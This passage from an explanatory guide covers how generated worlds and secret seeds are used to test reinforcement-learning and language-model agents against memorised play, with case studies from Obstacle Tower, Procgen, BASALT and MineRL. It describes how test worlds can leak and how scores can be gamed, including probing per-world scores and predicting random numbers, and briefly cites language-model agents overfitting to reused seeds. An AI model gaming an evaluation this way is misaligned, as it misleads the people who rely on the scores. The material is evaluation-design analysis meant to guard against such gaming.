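2. Train a second agent with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice, but give it only the time step. If several agents act together, add a number that identifies each one.
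3. Remove anything else that depends on the state of the world, such as a list of currently possible actions.
4. If the second agent fails, try another algorithm. MAPPO alone would have given a misleading result for the battle against 64 zerglings.
5. Run both agents on held-out seeds, along with one that acts at random, and compare the scores.

The second agent has to be trained from scratch. An agent trained with observations would probably fail if they were blanked out, even in a world where a fixed list of actions can win, because it never had to learn which action to take by timing alone.

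If the two trained agents score about equally well, players don't need to look at the world to do well in the benchmark. A large gap between their scores is weaker evidence that players do need to look, since a good list of actions may exist that neither algorithm found. Procgen's lower reference scores come from much the same test, in which policies were trained with blank observations.

The test detects open-loop play but not other kinds of memorised play. The pattern matcher from the painted corridors would easily beat an agent that sees only the time step on its training corridors, and its inability to read the signs would show only on held-out corridors.

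Designers can test for other abilities in the same way, by removing one source of information and retraining. Tessera and colleagues compared agents with and without memory in 37 cooperative tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. Memory reliably improved the score in only 16 (43%), although most of the tasks are meant to hide part of the world from each agent. The method has the same weakness as the time-step-only test. In Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards, memory brought no significant gain, and the researchers attributed this to algorithms that failed to use it well.

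Another of their measures needs no second agent. It estimates how well an agent's observation O predicts its action A:

observation–action relevance = I(O; A) / H(A)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the action, and I(O; A) is how much knowing the observation reduces it. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the observation always determines the action. But a high value doesn't prove that the agent is using what it sees. In the toy world of seed 42, the seven recorded moves start from seven different cells, so the player's position predicts every move and the recording scores 1. Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures capture statistical dependence, not cause. Training an agent that sees only the time step is a much more reliable way to detect replay in a world that never changes.

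### Every world must be solvable

Random generation produces unsolvable worlds unless the designer prevents it. If a generator blocked each cell of a four-by-four maze with probability one half, only 3,828 of the 65,536 equally likely mazes would be solvable, or about 6%.

Impossible worlds lower every player's score and shrink the differences between players. If 20% of the test worlds are impossible, an agent that solves 90% of the others scores 72%, and one that solves 50% scores 40%, so a difference of 40 points becomes 32. Impossible worlds can also create a false generalisation gap. If the developers remove them from the training set but not from the test, the better agent scores 90% in training and 72% in the test, even if it has memorised nothing.

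A designer can build worlds so that a solution always exists, or check afterwards that one does. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) did both for a three-dimensional survival game in which the player has to find and eat food. The game has 20 tasks, each with its own generator. The jumping generator, for example, surrounds the food with a chasm that the player can cross only at a certain point.

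Thirty-two volunteers with virtual reality headsets then played the 1,000 test worlds, 50 for each task. At least five people played each world. The researchers replaced worlds reported to be practically impossible. When they investigated, they found that only one, or 0.1% of those originally generated, was truly impossible.

Checking worlds with software instead of people is cheaper but can bias the test. A designer who keeps only the worlds that a particular solver finishes within a time limit discards the hardest solvable worlds along with the impossible ones.

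### Difficulty must be comparable

If some seeds are much easier than others, an agent can score well just by getting the easy ones. SMACv2 limits this in battles where both sides have the same number of units by giving them the same unit types, so a draw of strong units helps both.

For a related reason, the generator limits each of the rare units to a probability of 10%, which makes battles with many of them less common. Colossi are so powerful that if a team had many, the battle would become a contest over who uses them best. Banelings explode on contact, and in battles with many of them the agents learned to spread out and hide in corners so that the enemy's banelings might blow themselves up. Even with the limit, battles of the Zerg, the race with banelings, were harder than most others for every algorithm.

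*Avalon* adjusts for difficulty by comparing agents with people. The score puts a random agent at 0 and the average human at 1:

S = (agent's reward − random agent's reward) / (average human reward − random agent's reward)

If people average 10 points on a task and random play earns 2, an agent with 4 points scores 0.25. This scaling makes tasks easier to compare, but a world that is easy for people can still be unusually hard for software. Giving every agent the same test worlds is a simpler precaution, and *Avalon* does that too.

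Training may need a different rule for setting difficulty than testing does. When Albrecht and colleagues trained an agent on worlds of random difficulty, it scored no better than random play because it almost never reached any food. When they made the worlds harder after each success and easier after each failure, the same algorithm scored 0.20 on average. In a test, adjusting difficulty this way would give stronger agents harder worlds, so the agents' scores would not be comparable.

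### A bare seed hides the cause of a failure

Even with a good generator, a score on random seeds doesn't show why an agent fails. Suppose two agents both win in 60% of the toy worlds. The first always wins if the doorway is in one of the bottom three rows and always loses if it is in one of the top two. The second wins 60% of the time wherever the doorway is. The first probably can't find its way to high doorways, while the second has some other problem.

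Kirk and colleagues' main criticism of seed-only generation is that it is a black box, because researchers can choose how many seeds to use for training but not what differs between the worlds. To find out which feature caused a failure, they have to label the generated worlds by hand or take the generator apart. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 (38%) used this kind of generation, some along with other controls.

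The alternative is to give the generator named settings that a researcher can change one at a time. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. Suppose an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test can then use:

- values from training, such as friction 0.5 and gravity 1
- familiar values in a new combination, such as friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5
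- values outside the training range, such as friction 0.2 and gravity 0.5.

According to the survey, the last kind will probably be the hardest, and there is no reason to expect standard methods to cope with it. With only a seed, it is hard even to confirm that a test world contains a new combination.

Kirk and colleagues still think testing on held-out seeds should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, even though it does little more than rule out memorisation. Generators are also often the only practical way to get enough variety in the layouts. Kirk and colleagues recommend using named settings for the features under study and a seed for the rest.

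*Avalon* works this way, with separate controls for features such as cliff height, the number of predators and gap width. Scores varied widely between tasks, which the overall average hides. After 500 million steps of training on the 16 basic tasks, the best agent averaged 0.23 across all 20 tasks, but it scored 0.73 on eating nearby food, 0.33 on climbing and zero on throwing. It averaged 0.04 on the four tasks that combine several skills. Agents trained only on the basic tasks did at least as well on these four as agents trained on all 20, but the scores were too low to be strong evidence that they had learned to combine skills.

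Named settings help only with features that someone included and then varied. *Avalon*'s standard benchmark mainly changes the terrain. It keeps fixed the appearance of plants and animals and the size and weight of objects, although the generator could change them, so its scores don't measure how agents would cope with those changes.

The test worlds need to be secret even if the settings can be controlled. *Avalon* is deterministic, and its developers published the 1,000 test worlds with recordings of people's actions in each one. Replaying the best recordings should therefore earn at least the average human score. Albrecht and colleagues advise against training an agent to imitate these recordings and then testing it in the same worlds, and note that new worlds are easy to generate.

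### Generated tests for language-model agents

The same design choices arise in tests of language-model agents. BALROG, a 2024 benchmark, has models play existing games, most of which predate the current interest in such agents. Kirk and colleagues had already classified five of these games as reinforcement learning environments.

| Environment | What can vary between worlds | How a researcher varies it |
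|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Starting state, including the layout | Seed only |
| Crafter | Starting state | Seed only |
| MiniHack | Starting state | Seed and named settings |
| BabyAI | Starting state and goal | Seed and named settings |
| TextWorld | Starting state, rules, observations and goal | Seed and named settings |

The table shows what each environment can vary, though a benchmark may vary less. In NetHack, a new seed changes the dungeon but not the rules, monsters or items. A recording therefore fails, but general knowledge of the game is still useful.

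Researchers disagree about whether that makes NetHack a good test. Kirk and colleagues recommend it for studying generalisation that doesn't depend on vision, because it is complex but needs little computing power for images. Albrecht and colleagues consider it unsuitable because even people struggle to master it and need extensive game-specific knowledge. This objection may apply differently to language models, which can learn some of that knowledge from text about NetHack. A good score could then reflect both an ability to handle new dungeons and facts learned in advance, and changing the seed wouldn't separate the two.

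AndroidWorld tests agents that operate a phone. It fills in task templates with random values, such as the name and number of a contact to add, while the apps and templates stay fixed. Replaying a recording of the taps and typing would enter the old name and fail. But a script that copied the new name from the instruction into the same box would often succeed without examining the screen. These random values change what the agent has to type more than the order of its steps, so they protect better against exact replay than against a memorised procedure.

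SMAC is also used to test language models. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) describes an earlier system, LLM-SMAC, in which a language model writes a program in advance to command the units. The program is a decision tree that chooses actions by checking conditions in the battle, so it is closed-loop by the definition used here, although the paper calls it open-loop. In the paper's own system, each unit has a model that observes the battle and plans during it. A program written for one fixed battle could still rely on details of that battle, so SMACv2's random teams are a useful test for both systems.

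Newer environments for language-model agents are increasingly generated automatically. Li and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. Symbolic methods build environments from explicit rules, often as code, and can check the results against those rules. Neural methods train a network to predict what happens after each action, so they can produce a much wider range of situations, but their feedback is less reliable.

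The same survey lists four qualities to check in a generated environment: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real thing. Researchers have several established ways to check correctness but have studied the other three much less. Diversity matters most for memorised play, and the toy generator's harmless enemy shows why counting worlds is a poor way to measure it.

Training a time-step-only version of a commercial language model would usually be impractical. Designers can instead save the commercial model's actions from successful episodes and replay them on new seeds, both unchanged and with new names or numbers filled in from the instructions. If these replays often succeed, the generator needs to vary more of what determines the correct actions.

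## How is a test on secret seeds run, and how can the secret leak?

The organisers of a secret-seed test draw seeds that the participants don't know, run every agent in the worlds generated from those seeds, and combine the scores. They can leak part of the secret without publishing any seeds, for example by reusing the same few worlds, returning detailed scores, or letting agents practise in the test worlds.

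### The Obstacle Tower Challenge

Unity, which makes software for building video games, ran a public test of this kind in 2019. In its game Obstacle Tower, the player climbs a tower floor by floor, past obstacles, enemies, puzzles and locked doors. Falling into a pit, touching an enemy or running out of time ends the episode. The seed determines the floor plans, room contents, textures and lighting. Some platforms and enemies move at random, so the game also has in-episode noise.

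Unity chose generated towers so that an agent would have to cope with any tower, not just one. Agents could train in 100 towers, and the test used five others built by the same rules, as Unity's *Announcing obstacle tower challenge winners and open source release* explains. The contest ran from 11 February to 24 May. According to Unity's *Obstacle tower challenge round 2 begins today*, more than 350 teams sent in over 2,000 entries in the first round, and an agent had to climb an average of five floors in unseen towers to qualify for the second.

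In *Obstacle Tower*, Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) measured how much changing the tower affected performance. They tested 15 Unity employees and two learning methods, PPO and Rainbow, in a 25-floor version. The table gives the average number of floors climbed.

| Player | One fixed tower | New towers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained in the fixed tower | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Rainbow, trained in the fixed tower | 7.0 | 1.0 |
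| PPO, trained in 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Rainbow, trained in 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| People, after five minutes of practice | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Rainbow's score fell from seven floors to one when the tower changed. Juliani and colleagues think it had probably memorised the way to the key and the locked door. Training in 100 towers more than tripled its score in new ones. People did about equally well in both conditions.

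### Drawing the seeds and keeping them out of reach

Every agent should face the same worlds regardless of its actions, and a single continuing stream of random numbers can't guarantee that. *Driver Dojo* (2022), a driving benchmark, instead uses a master generator only to produce seeds. After every reset, it produces one seed for the road map and another for the traffic, so the same master seed always gives the same series of roads and traffic.

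The organisers then have to keep only one number secret, but anyone who learns it can build every test world. They also have to record the settings, because the same master seed can produce different maps under different settings. In *Driver Dojo*, for example, a test of 100 maps with one traffic scenario each uses different maps from a test of 100 maps with two scenarios each.

Next, the organisers have to stop the agent from reading the seed. Unity's instructions for rehearsing a submission put the agent and the game in separate containers (sealed software packages) connected over a network. The rehearsal used seeds 101 to 105, and the real test used five different ones. Keeping the agent and the game apart matters because a program that runs alongside a game can sometimes inspect it. For example, the NetHack Learning Environment includes commands that return the random number generator's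 current seeds. Küttler and colleagues, who built it, have a rule against tampering with the generator, and an agent with no access to the generator can't break that rule, even by accident.

Participants in the Obstacle Tower Challenge couldn't build the test towers at home either, because the version they could download accepted only training seeds. The five secret seeds were 1001 through 1005, so without this restriction a team could have trained on the first few thousand towers and included all five by chance. A seed drawn at random from all 64-bit numbers would be safe from this kind of guess even without the restriction, because it has about 18 billion billion possible values.

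### Submitting the training program

A year later, the organisers of the Procgen competition asked participants for the program that trains an agent, and did the training themselves. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, describe the procedure:

1. A team submits code for training an agent and for running it. Trained networks are against the rules, and the server deletes large files.
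2. The server trains a separate agent for each game, for 8 million steps. Each run gets one graphics processor for two hours.
3. In the generalisation test, the agent can train on only 200 levels of each game.
4. The server runs the trained agent on 1,000 randomly sampled levels.

The organisers also wrote four new games that participants never had access to. In the second round, these games made up half the score and six public games the other half. Retraining was essential for the new games because participants could not have trained on them beforehand. Retraining also kept networks that had practised on thousands of public levels out of the test.

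The limit of 200 makes memorisation easier to detect. In NetHack, Küttler and colleagues found that the gap between training scores and scores on 100 held-out seeds was small for agents trained on at least 1,000 seeds.

Ten teams reached the final, where the server trained their programs both with and without the limit on levels. The scores below are averages over 20 games on Procgen's normalised scale.

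| Entry | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 (1st) | 0.768 (1st) |
| MSRL | 0.529 (2nd) | 0.670 (7th) |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 (8th) | 0.734 (2nd) |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.200 | 0.370 |

All ten finalists scored lower when limited to 200 levels, and some moved five or six ranks, so a contest without the limit would have favored partly different methods. The published scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three trials. If trial scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

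The organisers enforced the limit by setting the number of levels to 200 whenever a program created an environment. In the forum thread *Selecting seeds during training*, started by Leckofunny, participants discussed whether a program could choose its own levels, starting with easy ones. One pointed out that this might get round the limit, since a program that used 200 easy levels and then 200 hard ones would have trained on 400 in total. Counting the distinct levels used over the whole training run would close this loophole.

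### How many worlds does a test need?

Suppose an agent has a true success rate of p and makes one attempt in each of n randomly drawn worlds. The usual error in its measured success rate, called the standard error, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an agent that wins half the time, the formula gives these values:

| Number of worlds | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 22 percentage points |
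| 25 | 10 percentage points |
| 100 | 5 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points |

With five worlds per test, an agent with a 50% win rate wins at least four times in 19% of tests, so it could easily be mistaken for a much better one. To distinguish it from an agent with a 60% win rate, the organisers need to test each on about 200 worlds for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. They may need fewer if both agents play the same worlds, because an easy set then helps both.

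Repeating the test in the same worlds is a poor substitute for adding worlds. Juliani and colleagues recommend five runs in each of five towers, with different random seeds for the agent. The extra runs reduce only part of the uncertainty:

variance of the average = V_world / m + V_run / (m × k)

Here m is the number of worlds and k is the number of runs in each. V_world measures how much the agent's average score differs between worlds, and V_run measures how much its score differs between runs in the same world. If an agent always wins in half of a generator's worlds and always loses in the rest, five runs in each of five worlds give a standard error of 22 percentage points, while one run in each of 25 worlds gives 10.

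The Obstacle Tower Challenge gave its participants a practical demonstration. One of them submitted more than 20 times and got results such as these:

| Submission | Floors climbed in the five towers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 6, 6, 10 | 6.4 |
| B | 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6.4 |
| C | 5, 5, 6, 5, 10 | 6.2 |

The test is less precise than the small changes in the average suggest. Judging by the spread between towers in submission A, the standard error for new towers is about 0.9 floors, several times the difference between the submissions. The fifth tower always gave the highest score, and without it the averages would have been 5.5, 5.75 and 5.25. Another participant's agent always failed on floor 2 of that tower. The organisers checked the tower and found nothing unusual. It evidently suited one agent and not the other, and with only five towers it counted for a fifth of everyone's score.

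### The average or the worst score?

Some researchers judge an agent by its worst score instead of its average. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 games with generated levels. Their software searches for short, readable programs that control a game character, tests each one on 5 to 50 seeds, depending on the game, and keeps the lowest score.

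They give two reasons for scoring a program by its minimum result rather than its average. A lucky starting position can produce a very high score on one seed, which would raise the average but not the minimum. Using the minimum also saves time, since the search can drop a program as soon as one result is worse than the best minimum so far. On average, the search needed only 1.07 runs per program.

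For comparison, Gumin and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO and published both kinds of score for them:

| Game | PPO's worst score | PPO's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chase | 35 | 62.0 |
| Pathfinding | 2 | 7.6 |
| MouseCats | 595 | 3,031.4 |

In Pathfinding, the best program never scored below 8, so it was far more reliable than PPO. The comparison gives only minimum scores for the programs, so it is less clear how far ahead the best one was on average.

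Scoring by the minimum result across test worlds heavily penalises memorised play. A library of recordings that covers 80% of a generator's worlds averages 80%, but its chance of winning in all of 50 random worlds is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The minimum also penalises agents that don't replay recordings. An agent that wins 90% of the time has a 59% chance of winning in all of five worlds, but only a 0.5% chance of winning in all of 50. Minimums from tests of different sizes are therefore not comparable, whereas averages are, apart from their different standard errors.

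One impossible world would also give every agent the lowest possible score. Gumin and colleagues designed their generators to avoid such worlds, but an organiser who is less sure of the generator should rank agents by their average score and report the minimum as well.

### Scores that give away the worlds

The Obstacle Tower Challenge used the same five towers in the same order for every submission, and participants could see their result for each tower. Some thought the phrase "random five seeds" on the contest page meant that the towers changed, until the organisers corrected them. There is no sign that anyone exploited the fixed towers, but the ten-junction corridor shows how someone could.

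Suppose a secret corridor has ten left-or-right junctions, and the score is a tenth of a point for each junction passed before the first mistake. A participant submits the list "always left" and scores 0.3, so the fourth turn must be a right turn. The participant corrects it and submits again. Each submission reveals the next mistake, so the participant needs six submissions on average, and never more than 11, to get a perfect score. If the score is instead one point for finishing and nothing otherwise, the participant has to try up to 1,024 lists.

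With five secret corridors and a separate score for each, the participant can work on all five at once and still needs at most 11 submissions. The program has to identify the corridor it is in, which it can do by counting episodes if the order never changes, or by recognising a picture on the first wall. If only the average score is reported, the participant can still search by changing one turn in one corridor at a time and seeing whether the average rises or falls, which takes at most 51 submissions.

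Participants can also benefit from repeated submissions without trying to learn anything about the worlds. Suppose 20 agents each win half the time, independently of one another. If they all play in five worlds, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them wins in all five. A team that submits all 20 and keeps the best score will usually look much better than it is. With 100 worlds, the best of the 20 would on average win in only about 59% of them.

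The problem also affects tests of language-model agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark whose developers found agents overfitting to seeds that its automatic judge had reused.

Organisers can limit the number of submissions, return only a rounded average, shuffle the worlds and restart the agent before each world. A better remedy is to use one set of secret seeds for feedback during the contest and a second, unused set for the final ranking. Drawing new seeds for every submission also works, but some agents then get easier worlds than others, so the sample has to be large. With 1,000 levels per game, as in the Procgen competition, these differences in difficulty matter little.

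### Seeds published for reproducibility

The BASALT benchmark, published in 2023, uses public test seeds. It has four Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall, building an animal pen and building a house in a village. A program can't easily score the beauty of a waterfall, so people watch videos of two agents and judge which did better. Under the rules, researchers test on 11 specified seeds for each task, and the paper lists all 44.

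This makes comparisons easier, since the judges can watch different agents attempt the same task in the same place. But anyone can build the 44 worlds and explore them. In the cave task, an agent has three minutes to find a cave, and a developer who has already found one can store the route. A stored route would probably work less well for the animal pen, because the animals move.

The published seeds still work as held-out seeds if researchers keep them out of training and development, but readers have to trust that the researchers did so. Even careful researchers may try several versions of an agent and report the one that did best on those seeds.

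Unity kept its seeds secret until the contest ended, then released them with the game's source code. The team behind PyTorchRL, a software library, later tested an agent on the same five towers. PyTorchRL's *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment* reports that the agent averaged 23.6 floors after about 11 days of training on seeds 0 to 99, compared with 19.4 for the contest's winner.

The two results come from the same towers, but the test conditions differed. PyTorchRL's figure is the best of five attempts, and its developers could look up the seeds. There is no sign that they trained on the test towers, and an improvement of four floors is probably too large to be luck alone. A run on five new seeds would have been better evidence, and would have taken very little effort once the generator was public.

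### Random numbers that participants can predict

An unpublished seed can still leak through the world it generates. If the generator is public and has few possible seeds, a program can generate the world for each one and compare it with what is on the screen. It can then try moves in a private copy of the matching world and play only the ones that work.

A public NetHack server once used the time in seconds as its seed. A day has only 86,400 seconds, so anyone who knew roughly when a game had started had few seeds to check. NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* describes how, in 2009, a player worked out the seed after starting a game and used it to get unlimited wishes. The server's operators then switched to unpredictable seeds from the operating system.

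A simple generator's output can also reveal its internal state, however well the operators chose the seed. The developers of a later NetHack bot used a cluster of rented computers to predict the game's random numbers. After a person had played the first six minutes, the bot finished the game in about one more minute. The whole game took 2,087 turns, while Küttler and colleagues say a successful expert game takes tens of thousands.

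The bot had never encountered that dungeon, so its success did not come from memorised play. But changing the seed does not protect against the method it used. Shao and colleagues list predictable generators among the flaws that let agents score well without the ability being tested.

One remedy is to draw long seeds from the operating system and use a cryptographic generator, whose past output doesn't help anyone predict its future output. Another is *reseeding*, in which the game replaces its random state at intervals during an episode. NetHack does this, and the NetHack Learning Environment lets researchers switch it on or off. Reseeding soon makes predictions wrong, but the same seed and actions no longer produce the same episode, so researchers who want to replay an agent's game have to switch it off.

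### Practice in the test world

A player who can practise in the test world doesn't need to know its seed. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) deliberately allowed such practice because they wanted to measure how quickly an agent learns a new level after training on similar ones. They used 58 levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and set 11 aside for testing. Designers made these levels by hand, so there was no seed to hide, and the paper lists the test levels.

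An agent could play each test level for 1 million timesteps, or about 18.5 hours of game time. An episode lasted at most 4,500 timesteps, so the agent got at least 222 attempts, and its score was the average over all of them. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, with partial credit for distance, and a fast finish earned a bonus of up to 1,000.

The researchers included a simple method called JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), which ignores the screen and uses only the rewards. At first it explores by a simple rule and stores its action sequences with their average scores. As practice goes on, it replays the best sequences more and more often.

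| Player | Practice on the training levels | Score on the test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 |
| JERK | None | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438 |

JERK beat ordinary PPO by 28%, even though PPO could see the game. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to JERK's perfect memory and an exploration method designed for these games. Rainbow beat JERK without practising on any training levels, and PPO beat JERK after practising on them. The four people scored almost four times as much as JERK with only an hour on each test level.

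The benchmark included noise within episodes. Each action lasted four frames, and a quarter of the actions took effect one frame late. This noise was milder than the sticky actions that made the Brute fail in Atari games, where a delay could last several frames. JERK also stored an average score for each sequence, so one lucky run had less influence, and it got credit for every step to the right even when a replay later failed. These features probably explain why replay still worked, though not very well. JERK's score corresponds to roughly a fifth of a level.

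If the test had counted only the first attempt at each level, JERK would have had nothing to replay. But the benchmark was meant to measure learning from limited practice, and that rule would have eliminated the practice. A designer who wants to keep it can generate a new world for every episode, so the agent can learn the rules of the game but can't replay a stored route. If the worlds have to stay the same, running a replay method such as JERK at least shows how many points an agent can earn without using its observations.

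### Secrecy or reproducibility?

Secret seeds make a test harder to check. When the participant's agent kept failing in the fifth tower, only the organisers could look at that tower, and everyone else had to accept their answer. Secrecy also slows research, because every test has to go through the organisers' server. One participant asked for the seeds after the contest partly because testing had been so slow. If the server closes, nobody can add a new result to the old ranking.

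Publishing the seeds solves these problems but makes stored routes useful again. The harm grows as more developers compare more agents on the same worlds. Rules against training on the test seeds help only if people follow them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they do.

Organisers can reduce the conflict by publishing the seeds after each contest and using new ones for the next. Before the contest, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which lets everyone confirm later that the seeds didn't change. They should add a long random string to the list before computing the fingerprint, because otherwise a participant could guess seeds such as 1001 to 1005 and check them against it.

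Researchers can often reproduce a result without the original seeds. If the generator and the agent are public, another laboratory can draw 1,000 seeds of its own and should get the same score to within a few percentage points. A matching score on new seeds is stronger evidence than an identical score on the original ones, because it can't depend on anything peculiar to the original worlds. This approach works well for games that run fast and need little compute, such as Procgen. Fixed seeds make more sense when a person has to judge every episode, as in BASALT, or when the organisers can't release the generator.

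Organisers can retrain submissions on their own computers, which tests whether a training program works again when someone else runs it and keeps the test worlds secret. The MineRL competition did this in its final round, using a new set of textures. In *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*, Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) warn that retraining takes a lot of computing power, and they limited it to the top ten teams, with up to five attempts each. The Procgen organisers retrained entries throughout their contest, which received 4,805 submissions and produced more than 172,000 trained agents.

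## Which parts of a demonstration still work in a new world?

Replaying a whole recording usually fails in a new world, but parts of it may still work. A part carries over if the right actions don't depend on anything the seed changes. In Minecraft, the steps for crafting a wooden pickaxe are the same in every world, but the route to the nearest tree differs. Researchers have found several ways to reuse the parts that carry over and adapt the rest.

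### The MineRL diamond competitions

A yearly competition that began in 2019 asked participants to build an agent that could find a diamond in Minecraft. As Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) explain in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, every episode began at a random place in a random world. The agent saw a small image and a list of what it was carrying, and chose 20 actions per second. The episode ended when the agent found a diamond, died or reached 18,000 steps (15 minutes of game time).

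Diamonds are 2 to 10 times rarer than other ores, and a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine them. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021) point out in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* that an agent exploring at random has practically no chance of getting one. They gave participants over 800 hours of recorded human play to learn from, which amounts to more than 60 million steps.

An agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items:

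| Item | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A submission's score was its average total over 100 episodes. An agent that collected everything up to the stone pickaxe in every episode would score 99, while one that found a diamond in a tenth of its episodes and earned nothing in the rest would score 157.

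In 2021 the contest had two tracks. The intro track allowed any technique, including hand-written scripts, but still tested agents on seeds that participants hadn't seen. The research track was meant for general learning methods. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, published these rules for it:

- Participants can't write any of the agent's behaviour by hand. For example, they can't add an action that walks forward for two seconds, or make the agent switch policies when it picks up a certain item.
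- Actions and inventory items appear as coded lists of numbers, so participants can't tell which numbers stand for "attack" or "log".
- In the final round, teams submit their training code. The server trains each agent for four days, with at most 8 million steps of play, in a private version of the game that uses a different code.
- The server deletes files larger than 30 MB, to keep out networks that have already trained on the public data.

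Changing the action code breaks a stored list of actions even in the world where it was recorded, because the numbers that used to mean "attack" may now mean something else. A learning program can adapt because the organisers recode the human recordings in the same way. The 2019 final also changed the action code and combined this with new textures, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. New seeds alone would have changed the landscape but left the controls and the look of the game unchanged.

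### Why crafting can follow a script and finding a tree can't

*Create a Bot to Find Diamonds in Minecraft* (Labonne, 2022) includes a script of 543 actions, lasting about 27 seconds, for seed 21, where the player starts in front of a tree. The player steps forward five times, attacks the trunk 61 times, looks up, attacks another 240 times, and then jumps forward to reach the last piece of wood. The script chopped down the whole tree. Labonne expected that with another seed it would attack a tree that wasn't there, but doesn't report testing this.

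The organisers of the 2021 contest gave intro-track participants a complete agent of this kind, which followed a predefined sequence of actions from start to finish. AIcrowd's *Notebooks* lists it as "Meet Bulldozer the lumberjack". Kanervisto and colleagues don't give its score. They report that 16 teams beat "the baseline" in the intro track, but don't say which of the three official baselines they mean.

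A second official agent kept the script for crafting but used a neural network to chop trees. According to AIcrowd's *Behavioural cloning baseline for the Intro track*, the network plays for 2,000 steps, and then a fixed list of 806 actions takes over:

1. Craft planks four times, sticks twice and a crafting table once.
2. Tilt the view down by 10 degrees, 18 times, and dig briefly.
3. Jump and place the crafting table underneath.
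4. Make a wooden pickaxe at the table and hold it.
5. Dig straight down for 600 steps to reach stone.

Step 2 always ends with the player looking straight down, whatever the starting view. The network may leave the view anywhere between straight up and straight down, a range of 180 degrees. Eighteen downward tilts of 10 degrees cover that range, and the view can't go past straight down. Like the conformant plans described earlier, this step removes a difference between worlds without observing it.

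But the script can't make up for a shortage of wood. One log makes four planks. The sticks use four planks, the table four and the pickaxe three, so the player needs 11 planks, which takes three logs. With only two logs, the script makes the sticks and the table but has no planks left for the pickaxe, and the player can't collect stone without one. *Scaling Imitation Learning in Minecraft* (2020) also distinguishes between resources a player has to find and items the player builds from them, and identifies this chain of dependencies as a reason reliable policies are hard to learn.

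The combined agent averaged 8.6 points. Reaching stone is worth 35, so the agent did so in at most a quarter of its episodes. Labonne built a similar agent whose script continued to a stone pickaxe, and reported that most runs went worse than the one shown in the tutorial. For example, the player might start in water or in an area without trees.

Kanervisto and colleagues explain the difference between the two jobs by how easy each is to program. Crafting needs only an if-then rule that selects the right action once the player has the materials. Chopping a tree requires finding one and walking to it, which is hard to program, but agents can learn to do it.

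Crafting was the harder part for learning agents. A player makes a wooden pickaxe only once per episode, after placing a crafting table and looking at it, so an agent gets very little practice. The research-track agents' success rates fell sharply at this step, but the intro-track winner's did not.

### What the competition results show

| Contest | Best score | Hand-written behaviour allowed? |
|---|---|---|
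| 2019 | 61.61 | No |
| 2020 | 39.55 | No |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | No |
| 2021, intro track | 645.55 | Yes |

The 2020 figure excludes a team that scored over 70, which the organisers later disqualified for breaking the rules. Nobody obtained a diamond in any contest that banned hand-written behaviour.

WinOrGoHome, the team that won the intro track, got 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. Diamonds account for about 215 of its 645.55 points. The other 430 are 79% of the 547 points available before the diamond, so the agent usually made a lot of progress even when it didn't find one.

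WinOrGoHome trained this agent by reinforcement learning rather than scripting it. The agent was one neural network with 20 hand-designed actions and extra rewards to guide it. Training used 2.5 billion frames, over 300 times the research track's limit of 8 million.

The runner-up, X3, scored 442.38 and relied much more on hand-written rules. Its agent used a *behaviour tree*, a set of fixed rules for choosing the next task, for everything except chopping trees, which it had learned by imitation. The rules responded to the game, for example by using colours to recognise certain blocks, so the agent was closed-loop throughout. Kanervisto and colleagues say it made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and got a diamond in 10%. Under the reward table, those rates would give at least 485 points, so they probably come from different runs from those used for the official score.

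X3 also won the research track, with 76.97 points. Comparing one team's results in both tracks removes some of the differences in skill, but not the difference in training. The research agents had no scripts and also much less practice, since eight million steps are only about 444 full episodes. The results show that knowledge of Minecraft and extra training together help a lot, but not how much each contributes.

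### Diamonds since 2021

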